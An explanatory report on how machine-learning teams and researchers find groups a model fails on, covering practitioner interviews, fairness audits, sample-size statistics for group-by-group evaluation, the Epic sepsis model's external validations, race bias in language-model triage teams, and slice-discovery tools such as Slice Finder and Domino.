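Participants typically began with the confusion matrix and looked for the rooms the model mixed up most often. Two experienced participants started with rare errors instead, because they expected these to reveal the hardest cases.

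The next step depended on experience. Participants who had built many vision models first tried other designs and training settings, and looked at the pictures last. Those with less experience went straight to the data, partly because they did not know how to improve the model itself.

When participants did examine the pictures, they compared those the model got wrong with those it got right and looked for objects that might explain the difference. Some used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the model's answer. Participants then guessed at specific causes, such as too few unusual beds in the training data, or the model relying on tables, which appear in kitchens as well as dining rooms.

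Only three participants tested their guesses before trying to fix the model. One, who suspected that a model associated kitchens with the colour white, would hide everything in a picture that was not white and see whether the model became more confident. The others usually changed the data or the model, retrained, and checked whether the results improved. This can raise accuracy without revealing what was wrong, so the team cannot tell where else the same weakness might appear.

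The participants also disagreed about when to stop. One wanted accuracy above 95% because the users' safety was at stake, one would have accepted accuracy that matched the rate at which people agree with one another, and others would have left the decision to the business. They would therefore have disagreed about where the same model was competent.

This way of searching finds errors that appear in the test pictures, but it did not lead most participants to the planted difference between the web photographs and the users' own. A difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. The interviewers stressed where both kinds of picture came from, yet only two participants, both highly experienced, worried about how the shift would affect the model. Several others thought it unimportant because they would try to get representative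 training data anyway. Three quarters of the participants with moderate or high experience discussed looking for hidden failures only after the interviewer prompted them.

These were one-hour conversations about a hypothetical model. A team with several weeks and access to real users might have noticed more, but the participants also did not face the deadlines and competing demands of a real project.

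Team members may think of weaknesses that the test data does not reveal. Holstein and colleagues describe teams that met to imagine everything that could go wrong, and a few that asked job candidates about fairness. One team working on automatic image captions discussed possible problems and designed its test set to reveal them. It found that the captions often called female doctors nurses, and traced the error to an imbalance in the training data.

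A hunch like this takes almost no effort and can come before anyone has collected data, but it depends on what the people involved have seen or can imagine. A product manager for a search engine said that the team looked for biases it suspected, but had "accidentally stumbled upon" many strange ones that nobody would have expected.

User studies involve more people, but often still very few. One chatbot researcher had only eight or ten participants at a time. If a group makes up 5% of users, ten people chosen at random will include nobody from that group about 60% of the time. Choosing participants for diversity makes a group more likely to be included if the team thought to select for it. According to Deng and colleagues, companies have involved users more in testing since 2023, but usually late in development, after settling the main features.

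### What teams learn after release

Customer complaints can reveal weaknesses that nobody on the team would have noticed. In one case that Holstein and colleagues report, many customers complained that an image-captioning product recognised celebrities from some countries but regularly misidentified major celebrities from others. The product was sold worldwide and any fan could see the mistake, so many people could report it.

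Complaints are much less useful when the people affected cannot see the error. If a hospital's algorithm passes over a patient for extra support, the patient may never learn that the algorithm exists. Users may also stop using a product that works poorly for them without complaining, so the company receives fewer complaints from the group it serves worst. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a model works for everyone.

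A complaint does not show how widespread a problem is. A manager on a translation product wanted a way to find a hundred more examples of a reported error, to convince colleagues that it was severe and worth fixing. Slice discovery, an automated search for groups of inputs with unusually many errors, can help find such examples.

A complaint arrives only after the failure has affected somebody. Yet one software engineer working on image classification described complaints as the normal way to learn about a problem: "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online."

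Journalists tend to report failures that readers can understand from one example, such as an offensive label on a photograph. A ten-point gap in accuracy between two groups may do more harm but is harder to notice or illustrate. Journalists can find such gaps if they obtain enough data. Boufaied and colleagues cite an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a system that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. ProPublica reported that COMPAS overestimated the risk for Black defendants compared with white ones. Bad publicity gives a company a strong reason to act, but it can also make publicity the company's main concern. Deng and colleagues mention an early study in which companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of actively looking for bias.

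An outside audit can measure a failure that a company has overlooked or chosen not to publish. Gender Shades required only access to the products and a suitable set of portraits. The researchers themselves chose which groups to compare, and they could tell each company the size of its performance gap, which a complaint or news story rarely does.

But auditors can test only products they can access and groups for which they have data. A hospital's internal system may be closed to them, and they can't use a set of parliamentary portraits to test how a product performs on children. Such audits also come late, as when the Gender Shades researchers tested products already on sale. Outside evaluators can start earlier if a developer gives them access before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done for some risk assessments. Deng and colleagues warn that such work is not truly independent when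 the company pays for it and sets the terms.

Monitoring means checking a model's inputs, outputs or errors regularly while it is in use. It can detect changes that no earlier test could have covered, such as a hospital's purchase of a new scanner. Deng and colleagues report that teams increasingly keep databases of failures and user-reported incidents, and that some work with customer-service staff to collect them.

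Monitoring only average accuracy can miss the same failures as testing only average accuracy, because a sharp drop for a small group could easily look like ordinary variation in the average. To measure accuracy, the team also needs to learn the correct answers. A clinic may find out within days whether a scan showed pneumonia, but a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

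Data quality needs continuing attention, but many of the practitioners whom Wang and Groth interviewed worked on it mainly in response to an audit or an incident, and regular risk assessments were rare. Some treated legal approval as permission for a team to do as it liked until the next major review.

### Why blind spots persist

A blind spot is a slice of data on which a model fails without anyone responsible for the model knowing. Greater awareness of bias in general may not remove blind spots, because practitioners may still lack the data, experience or authority to find them.

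The first obstacle to testing for fairness is often that a team does not know which demographic groups people belong to. Of the respondents Holstein and colleagues asked, 70% thought that tools for testing fairness without individual demographic data would be very or extremely useful. For example, privacy law or school policy usually prevents companies that make software for American schools from collecting such data about pupils. Figures for a whole school do not solve the problem, because the team may not know that only the school's gifted pupils use the product.

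Some teams tried to guess each person's group. One team working on automated hiring built a tool to estimate sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, but decided against using it because it was unreliable. Wrong guesses can hide a performance gap. Suppose a model is wrong for 30% of a small group and 10% of everyone else. If a third of the people the tool assigns to the group do not belong to it, and the model is wrong for 10% of them, the measured error rate for the group is about 23%. The tool may also be least accurate for the people the audit is about.

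Teams also differ from the people who use their products. The developer who dealt with the complaints about celebrities knew what Beyoncé looked like but could not have recognised a missing celebrity from Taiwan, so adding the right pictures was difficult even after the team knew about the weakness. The relevant groups also go beyond the usual categories. A technical director pointed out that for software that marks essays, the important difference might be whether the writer is a native speaker.

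De Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola (2026), in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development*, asked practitioners which early signs made them suspect that a project might produce a biased system. They interviewed or sent questionnaires to 25 people working on four projects at one software company in Brazil. They also followed discussions in two of the company's online groups and read testing documents from one project. Participants named several warning signs: uniform teams, failure to consider how users differ, unbalanced data, oversimplified settings, misleading measures and unsystematic testing.

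Participants believed that more varied teams would notice more problems. This is plausible, but the study did not compare what different teams found. Holstein and colleagues caution that hiring cannot provide all the cultural knowledge a product sold worldwide requires, and suggest recruiting outside experts for particular tasks.

Even a team that knows which groups to examine may test on the wrong data. Developers often collect one set of examples and divide it at random into training and test data. Both parts then have the same cameras, backgrounds and gaps. A shortcut that works on the training data will usually work on the test data too, so a model that relies on it will score well, as the pneumonia model did on new images from its training hospitals.

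One participant at the Brazilian company described training a model only on pictures of people against a plain background that contrasted with their skin and clothes. This made the task easier, but the system could not yet handle a crowded shopping centre. Test pictures with the same background would not have revealed this weakness.

Finally, looking for bias may be nobody's job. Holstein and colleagues found that practitioners often worked on fairness in their own time and that their companies generally did not reward them for it. Six years later, an interviewee told Wang and Groth about a procedure that the data team expected the legal department to review, while the legal department thought the data team was controlling it.

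In large organisations, knowledge about a dataset can also be split between teams. The people who collect the data may not know which details matter to the model, and those who train the model may not know what checks the data has had. One practitioner said that reconstructing a dataset's full history would mean chasing "five different teams and seven different tools." Without that history, a team cannot easily tell whether a group is missing because it was rare at the source or because an earlier step removed it.

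Information is also divided when a product is built on another company's general-purpose model, because the model's developer may not see the data of the product's users. Deng and colleagues note that a company that wants to check its service for bias may find that a different organisation holds the sensitive data it needs. Each party may then have information that would help locate a weak domain, but not enough to find it alone.

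### How far to trust these studies

Most of this evidence is what practitioners told researchers. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some using more than one method. Only three reported contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and two ran controlled experiments. Researchers can learn from interviews why a team skipped a test, but interviews are a poor way to find out how many teams did so.

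The participants were also mostly Western. Deng and colleagues give conflicting figures for the share of studies with American participants (about 80% and 38%), but count only nine studies with participants from Asia. The Brazilian study and the interviews across 23 countries, with 51 participants between them, widen the geographic range a little. Most of the reviewed research concerns models that classify or predict, so it may not describe teams that build products on chatbots and other generative models.

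Practitioners who take part in studies may know more than those who don't. Holstein and colleagues approached teams whose products had received bad press, and thought they might have found unusually motivated people. Others refused to take part because they feared leaks or distrusted researchers. Wang and Groth selected people with some experience of legal compliance. If anything, this selection probably makes practitioners as a whole look better informed than they are.

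Researchers rarely check whether practitioners' beliefs about their own models are true. When a team says it has found no fairness problems, its model may have none, or the team may not have looked in the right place. A team's worry about a particular group may also be unfounded. Similarly, nobody tested whether projects with more of the warning signs from the Brazilian company produced models with larger performance gaps.

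Balayn and colleagues came closer to such a check because they had planted the flaws and could see what participants overlooked. But the model was hypothetical, so the study measured how well people search for unknown weaknesses, not how well they know a product they have worked on for years. To measure that knowledge, researchers could ask a product team to write down the accuracy it expects for each user group, then test the model on those groups.

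## Testing performance group by group

A disaggregated evaluation tests a model separately on each user group. The team must first choose the groups, the performance measure and the largest gap it will tolerate. It then collects cases with known correct answers from every group, computes each group's gap and the uncertainty in it, and decides whether to use the model for that group. Each choice can change the decision, and a team that chooses after seeing the results can easily make its model look better than it is. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) recommends that designers document their choices, the reasons for them and the trade-offs they made.

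### How many cases a group needs

Suppose a model gets 40 of 50 cases from one group right. Its measured accuracy is 80%, but another 50 cases from the same group would probably give a different figure. The usual 95% interval for an accuracy *p* measured on *n* cases is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The measured accuracy here is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 91%. If many teams used this method, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy.

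Suppose the model's overall accuracy is 92% and the team tolerates a gap of 5 points. The measured gap is 12 points, but its interval runs from about 1 to 23 points (treating the overall figure as exact), so the true gap could be above or below the tolerance. With 1,000 cases and the same measured accuracy, the interval would run from 9.5 to 14.5 points, and the model would clearly fail.

When the interval contains the tolerance, a trivial change can reverse the verdict. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) repeated fairness audits of the same models under different numerical settings, such as less precise arithmetic. Six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval contained the tolerance changed, and none of the other 43 did.

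A team can work out in advance how many cases it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs about

$$n\approx7.85\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

cases from each group. Telling 95% from 85% takes about 140. Smaller differences take many more: about 430 cases per group for 95% against 90%, and about 2,200 for 95% against 93%.

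If each of two groups makes up 1% of a product's traffic, a team that draws cases at random has to label about 14,000 to get 140 from each group. At five minutes a case, that would take a doctor almost 1,200 hours. Comparing one such group with everybody else takes fewer cases, about 10,000, because the estimate of accuracy for everybody else is then almost exact.

Some measures use only part of the sample. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that a model detects, so healthy patients don't count towards it. If 7% of a group have the disease, a team needs 2,000 patients from that group to get 140 who are ill. One comparison by race in *Same Model, Different People* used only 43 hospital stays in one group and 31 in the other, because it included only patients who later returned to hospital.

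Real audits often have too few cases. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits models that predict clinical risks, divided its test patients into 78 overlapping groups. The median group had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), researchers planted a 15-point gap, and their test confirmed it in about 9% of runs with 5 cases from the affected group and about 95% of runs with 120.

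*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that a test may be unable to give a conclusive result for a very small group, however large the gap. If a model turns down half of all applicants, it will turn down all four people in a group of four one time in 16, even if it treats them like everyone else. That is more often than the usual 5% limit for statistical significance allows, so results from those four people alone could never show that the model disadvantages their group.

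A team that reports "no significant gap" may therefore have learned almost nothing, especially about the smallest groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating such a group as unresolved. The team can then collect more data, merge groups or adopt a rule that doesn't depend on significance. Under such a rule, a hospital might have a doctor check every case from an unresolved group.

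### Too many groups to test

Merging groups can hide the failure the team is looking for. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A model accepts every Black man and white woman but rejects every Black woman and white man. It looks fair when tested by sex or by race alone, because it accepts half of each sex and half of each race. Gender Shades found a real case in which errors were concentrated in one such combination, darker-skinned women.

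Testing every combination of attributes quickly becomes impractical. For each yes-or-no attribute, a group's definition can require a yes, require a no, or ignore the attribute. Ten attributes therefore define 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups, including the whole population. Of these, 1,024 specify all ten attributes. Even if the cases were spread evenly across those 1,024 groups, a test set of 14,000 would contain only about 14 from each.

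With so many groups, chance alone produces many false alarms. If the model is equally accurate for everyone, and the team has enough data to test all 59,048 groups with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the team will wrongly flag about 2,950 groups on average. The team can demand stronger evidence by dividing the 5% by the number of groups, which keeps the risk of even one false alarm below 5%. But distinguishing 95% accuracy from 85% then takes about 580 cases per group instead of 140.

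There also has to be some limit on what counts as a group. As Kearns and colleagues note, someone could accuse any imperfect model of being unfair to the people it misclassified. They therefore consider only groups that a fixed type of rule can define from characteristics such as race and sex, and weight each group's gap by its size. A model passes if every group *g* satisfies

$$\alpha(g)\times\beta(g)\le\gamma$$

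where *α* is the group's share of the population, *β* is the difference between the model's acceptance rate for the group and its overall rate, and *γ* is the tolerance. They use a similar rule for false alarms. Because of the weighting, an auditor doesn't have to measure tiny groups precisely. But if *γ* is 0.01, a group that makes up 1% of the population passes even if the model rejects every member.

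Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a group that fails this test is, in general, about as hard as a well-known learning problem. Suppose a model accepts half of all applicants, and a rule based only on race, sex and age predicts its decisions better than a coin flip. Then the acceptance rate must be unusual among either the people the rule predicts will be accepted or those it predicts will be rejected. An auditor can find unfairly treated groups by looking for such a rule, but under standard assumptions in computer science, no method can always find one in a reasonable time as the number of attributes grows. This holds even for simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes.

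The proof concerns the worst case. Ten attributes define 59,048 groups, which a computer can check easily, so the main obstacle there is the shortage of data. Thirty attributes define about 206 trillion groups, too many to check individually, but ordinary learning methods often find good rules in practice. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to audit a model on a real dataset with 18 protected attributes. An audit like this can prove that a model treats some group unfairly, but such a group may still exist even if the audit finds none.

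### Making limited data go further

If teams know which group each case belongs to before they pay for labels, they can label 140 cases from each of the two groups, or 280 in all, instead of 14,000. To compute the model's overall accuracy from this sample, they have to weight each group's accuracy by the group's real share of the traffic. This structured sampling cannot help if the data don't record the group, or if fewer than 140 cases from it exist.

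Another option is to pool information across related groups. To estimate a model's accuracy for older Asian women, a team can also use the model's results for other older people, other Asian people and other women. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) does this with a statistical model of how performance varies with people's characteristics. On two public datasets and several partly artificial ones, its estimates were considerably more accurate than estimates based on each group's data alone, especially for small groups.

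Pooling works badly when a combination of characteristics has an effect of its own. In the example with Black men and white women, an estimate that added up the separate effects of race and sex would give every group an acceptance rate of 50%. The regression method includes a check of whether the statistical model fits the data, which can reveal such effects, but this check may also miss them when a group has very few cases.

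A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur, so that about 70% of the patients to whom it gives a 70% risk of a disease have it. A calibrated model can still overstate the risk for one group and understate it for another. Multicalibration, which Kearns and colleagues credit to independent work by Hébert-Johnson and others in 2017, requires the probabilities to be approximately right within every group in a large collection. The training method repeatedly searches for a group whose probabilities are wrong and corrects the model for that group. This search is a version of the same learning problem, so it can also be very slow in the worst case.

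A multicalibrated model can still perform better for some groups than for others. If 10% of a group have a disease, a model that gives every member a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated for that group but doesn't distinguish its ill members from its healthy ones. The developer still has to measure how well the model separates ill from healthy patients in each group.

### A sepsis model outside the vendor's hospitals

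A model can also perform well on average but poorly at a whole hospital. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better with early treatment. In 2018 Epic Systems, a major American supplier of patient-record software, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

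*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports a test of the model by University of Michigan researchers on 38,455 stays at their own hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

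Much of the difference from Epic's figures came from what each side counted as a success. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model can do well by this standard if it recognises patients whom doctors are already treating. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official US criteria and ignored scores that came after clinicians had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little clinical use, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

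One hospital's result was a poor guide to another's. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) found an average AUC of 0.65 across three studies of the model's first version. In one of those studies, the AUC at nine hospitals ranged from 0.54, which is hardly better than guessing, to 0.72.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, while Epic's own figures were 0.83 to 0.86. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, yet Epic said in August 2025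 that more than 100 organisations were still using it.

Even with the better version, hospitals needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could use a threshold of 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The results leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the scores then. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

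The result also depended on the definition of sepsis and the method of counting. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three established definitions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an untuned copy at the Tufts hospitals near Boston. Its AUC was 0.86 when the researchers counted each stay once, using its highest relevant score, but 0.62 when they regularly checked whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. Counting stays gave six false alerts for every true one. The repeated checks gave 24, which is closer to what a nurse on the ward would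 experience.

### Who counts as a group

Tuttle and colleagues also reported their results by age, for alerts at a score of 25 or above.

| Age | Stays with sepsis | Sepsis cases caught | False alarms among stays without sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35.2% | 0.8% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 58.9% | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67.1% | 32.2% | 0.75 |

The model had its lowest AUC among the oldest patients, but it missed the largest share of sepsis cases among the youngest, where nearly two thirds had no alert in time. There were only 54 cases among young patients, but even so, the interval for the share caught in time, roughly 22% to 48%, is far below the share caught among the oldest. Lowering the alert threshold for young patients would catch more cases but also cause more false alarms. The hospital has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to catch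 one more case before it can call either group badly served.

The choice of groups matters as much as the choice of measure. In the test by Dutta and colleagues, using the definition of sepsis on which the model was trained, the AUC ranged from 0.88 to 0.92 across racial categories but from 0.74 to 0.95 across levels of urgency on arrival, and was lowest for the most urgent patients. Reporting the results by race alone would have hidden this difference, although part of it may arise because very ill patients are hard to tell apart.

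Such results don't count many people under their own group. Dutta and colleagues had no recorded race for 13.9% of visits, which was more than the share from Black patients. Wong and colleagues put Native American, Middle Eastern, multiracial and several other groups of patients into a single category called "other", which contained seven sepsis cases at one of the four health systems. They had a practical reason to merge such small groups, but a Native American patient cannot learn from the study how well the model works for Native Americans.

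Legal limits on collecting demographic data extend well beyond American schools. EU data protection law forbids organisations from processing data on ethnic origin, health or sexual orientation unless a listed exception applies. A company can ask volunteers to state their group for a test, but volunteers may differ from other users. If it relies on its existing records instead, it can test only the groups that the designer of the original form chose to include.

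### Identical patients, different decisions

A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat otherwise identical patients differently. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, October 2026) showed this with teams of language models that decide how urgently emergency patients need care. The researchers took 120 real cases and made versions of each that differed only in the patient's stated race. Each team consisted of five copies of one model, which answered separately, discussed the case for two rounds and then passed their answers to a final step that made the decision. The researchers tested five models and four team designs, which differed in whose answers each copy could read.

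In all 20 combinations, the teams on average gave the Black version of a patient more urgent care than the white version. The average difference ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 of a level on a five-level scale. The largest difference is equivalent to moving about seven in every 100 patients by one level.

Comparing accuracy hardly revealed the difference. For 60 of the cases, Wang and colleagues compared the teams' decisions with the urgency level the hospital had recorded. The average error was between 0.71 and 1.01 levels, and it differed between the Black and white versions by at most 0.044 in every combination. Moving a patient up a level can bring the decision closer to the recorded level or further from it, so the effects on accuracy partly cancel out.

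Checking the written decisions one by one would not have revealed the problem either, because each looked reasonable alone. In a further run, two of the models had to explain their answers, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind differing decisions mentioned race. Swapping the race label did reveal the bias in single models before any discussion. It changed their answers by at least one level in 6.2% to 10.6% of comparisons, mostly towards more urgent care for the Black version. But this test could not predict the size of the difference in a team, because discussion increased it in some designs and reduced it in others, and the pattern varied between models. In April, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had argued in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, based on a study of two models negotiating over hospital triage, that fairness emerges from the interaction between models.

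Telling the final step to be fair, or removing every mention of race from its input, barely changed the difference, because the urgency levels it received already contained the bias. Asking every copy to correct its own bias made the difference larger in 17 of the 20 combinations.

Wang and colleagues had more success when they gave each copy a different racial version of the same patient. When all the copies could read one another's answers, the difference between those that saw the Black version and those that saw the white version shrank by 67% to 94%. The difference remained or grew when each copy could read only the previous copy's answer. Removing race from the case before any copy saw it was simpler and eliminated the difference with little effect on accuracy, but this works only if nothing else in the record reveals the patient's race.

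The experiment was small, and the same 120 cases appeared in every combination, so the 20 results are not independent evidence. The cases came from a single source, and no hospital was using these teams. Even so, the average difference favoured the Black version in 57 of 60 runs and was zero in the other three.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a hospital should run the complete system on matched versions of the same patient and compare the final decisions. The tester doesn't need to know the correct decisions, and usually needs fewer cases than when comparing different patients, because each patient is compared with themselves. The test shows that a group label changed the decision, but not which decision was right. The tester must also be able to change the group and nothing else, which is easy when the group is a word in a written record but much harder with a chest X-ray.

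## Searching for failures nobody thought to test

Testing a model group by group only works for groups somebody has thought of. If a model does badly on photographs taken through a wet windscreen, and its team has never considered such photographs, they are a blind spot. The failure becomes a known weakness once someone responsible for the model learns of it, even if the model stays the same.

Random errors have no describable feature in common. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 photographs wrong. If 30 of the 50 show a wet windscreen, and few of the 950 it got right do, the team has found a weak slice. If the errors are spread evenly over every kind of photograph, there is no weak slice. But a team can look for patterns only in the features it has examined, so some errors that look random may belong to a blind spot.

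### Searching the recorded attributes

When the data form a table, a computer can check combinations of attributes that nobody suspected. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) presented a tool for this, Slice Finder, in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*. Their example is a model that predicts from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They measured its errors by log loss, which penalises confident wrong answers most. A perfect model scores 0, and one that gives every case a 50% chance scores 0.69. The model averaged 0.35 overall, but scored 0.41 on men, 0.22 on women and 0.56 on the roughly 400 people with doctorates.

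Slice Finder compares each slice *S* with all the data outside it, *S′*, and computes an effect size:

$$\phi=\sqrt{2}\,\frac{\psi(S)-\psi(S')}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{S'}^2}}$$

Here *ψ* is the average loss and *σ²* is the variance of the individual losses. An effect size of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart. The effect size for people with doctorates was 0.33, between the values that statisticians usually call small (0.2) and medium (0.5). People in professional occupations had a higher average loss (0.45) than men but a smaller effect size (0.18, against 0.28 for men). Men had the larger effect size because the tool compares them with women, on whom the model did unusually well.

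The tool first searches slices defined by a single attribute. It reports any slice that has a large enough effect size and passes a test of statistical significance, and does not divide that slice further. It divides the remaining slices by a second attribute, then a third. This favours large groups with short descriptions, but it can hide which group the model does badly on. If the model did badly only on men with doctorates, the tool might report everyone with a doctorate without dividing that group by sex.

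Checking so many slices produces false alarms. Slice Finder limits them with a false-alarm budget, which each test reduces and each discovery increases.

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, made it practical to search all the combinations in large datasets. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) explains the procedure. SliceLine starts with single attributes, then moves to pairs and larger combinations, scoring each slice on both its size and its errors and keeping a list of the worst. It saves time by skipping combinations that cannot qualify. If the user sets a minimum of 30 people and the data contain 12 widowed doctors, it can skip widowed doctors over 60, because there cannot be more than 12 of them.

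Both tools can combine only attributes that the table contains. A collection of photographs usually has no column for wet windscreens.

### How Domino searches images

Slice discovery methods look for groups of images, texts or recordings on which a model performs poorly when the data has no such columns. One of the best known is Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) developed at Stanford University. It needs a set of test images, their correct labels and the model's answers, and works in three steps.

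First, Domino turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places the image in a space where similar images lie close together. For everyday photographs it uses CLIP, a separate model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP places texts in the same space, so a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog".

Second, Domino sorts the images into clusters. It adjusts the clusters to make the following quantity, the log-likelihood, as large as possible:

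$$\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{k}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

There are *n* images and *k* clusters. Each factor describes one thing about image *i* and cluster *j*:

- *P(Sⱼ)* is the cluster's share of all the images.
- *P(zᵢ|Sⱼ)* measures how well the image's position *zᵢ* fits the cluster, which has the shape of a cloud that is densest in the middle.
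- *P(yᵢ|Sⱼ)* is the share of the cluster that has the same correct label as the image.
- *P(ŷᵢ|Sⱼ)* is the share of the cluster for which the model gave the same answer as for the image.

The inner sum runs over all the clusters because Domino does not know in advance which one an image belongs to. With only the first two factors, Domino would be an ordinary clustering method that groups images by appearance. The last two favor clusters in which the model makes the same kind of mistake, such as missing a car. The exponent *γ* sets the weight of these last two factors. They have no effect when *γ* is zero, and at high values Domino finds clusters with more errors, though the images may have less in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues set *γ* to 10.

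The model is usually right in most of the resulting clusters. Domino fits 25 clusters and reports those where the model's answers differ most from the correct labels. If 90% of the images in a cluster show cars but the model answers "car" for only 30%, Domino ranks that cluster high.

Third, Domino describes each reported cluster in words. It averages the positions of the cluster's images and subtracts the average position of the most common class. For a cluster of cars, this removes what all cars share. Domino then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one that best matches what is left.

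Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, applied Domino to a widely used image model that made 155 errors when detecting cars in 50,000 pictures. Several of these errors were cars that somebody had labelled as something else. Domino's slices included car interiors, racing cars, vintage trucks and police vehicles, as well as one group of images with nothing obvious in common. The developer still has to decide which of these failures matter. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, a self-driving car company may not mind if a model misses car interiors, but a sports broadcaster would mind a lot if it missed racing cars.

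Nobody has a full list of an ordinary model's weak slices, so testing Domino on such a model cannot show how many it misses. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore created weaknesses on purpose, by making a group rare in the training data, giving it wrong labels, or adding a shortcut. In one case they chose pictures so that neckties and glasses usually appeared together. The resulting model correctly found no necktie on 99.1% of the people without one, but on only 51.9% of the people without one who wore glasses.

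Across 1,235 such settings, Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For shortcuts in everyday photographs, its clustering step did worse than sorting the images by their correct label and the model's answer. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like this could give developers a false sense of security. Because CLIP was trained on data from the web, they also ask whether Domino might be less likely to find failures that affect underrepresented groups.

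### What people conclude from a slice

Even when a tool returns a weak slice, someone usually has to work out what its images have in common before the team can act. Johnson and colleagues tested how well people do this. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday scenes. For each of five objects (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four slices from Domino, four from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and four sets of randomly chosen errors, for a total of 60 slices. PlaneSpot takes its embeddings from the model under test rather than from CLIP, and also uses the model's confidence to form clusters.

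Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. Each slice was a set of 20 images, with red borders around those where the model had missed the object. For each slice, the students wrote a hypothesis about where the model did badly, such as on broccoli on pizza, and marked the images that fitted it. Three students saw each slice, and the study collected 180 hypotheses in total.

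The researchers then searched for images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They found at least 15 images for 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the performance gap between its images and a sample of images of the same object was more than 20 percentage points.

| Source of the slices | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the description (out of 20) |
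|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Overall, 51% of the hypotheses were correct. Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. Students found the slices from both tools easier to describe than the random errors, but about half of PlaneSpot's slices led them to a false hypothesis.

How well a description fitted the images did not predict whether it was correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images from Domino or PlaneSpot were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the two tools' slices. Students also often disagreed. All three gave the same description for only a quarter of these slices, and three different ones for 30%.

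The percentages are approximate because they depend on which images the researchers found. They searched with CLIP, which favoured pictures in which the object was easy to recognise. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the pictures that CLIP ranked highest for "a photo of broccoli", but in 58% of all the broccoli pictures. To allow for this, the researchers compared each sample with another that CLIP had found. They also drew the samples from the same pictures the tools had searched, so a sample could include some of the errors that had prompted the hypothesis. The main findings held in the other versions of the check they tried. The students had no special knowledge of the subject, and Johnson and colleagues note that doctors or content moderators might interpret slices from their own field differently.

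### Why an ordinary group can look weak

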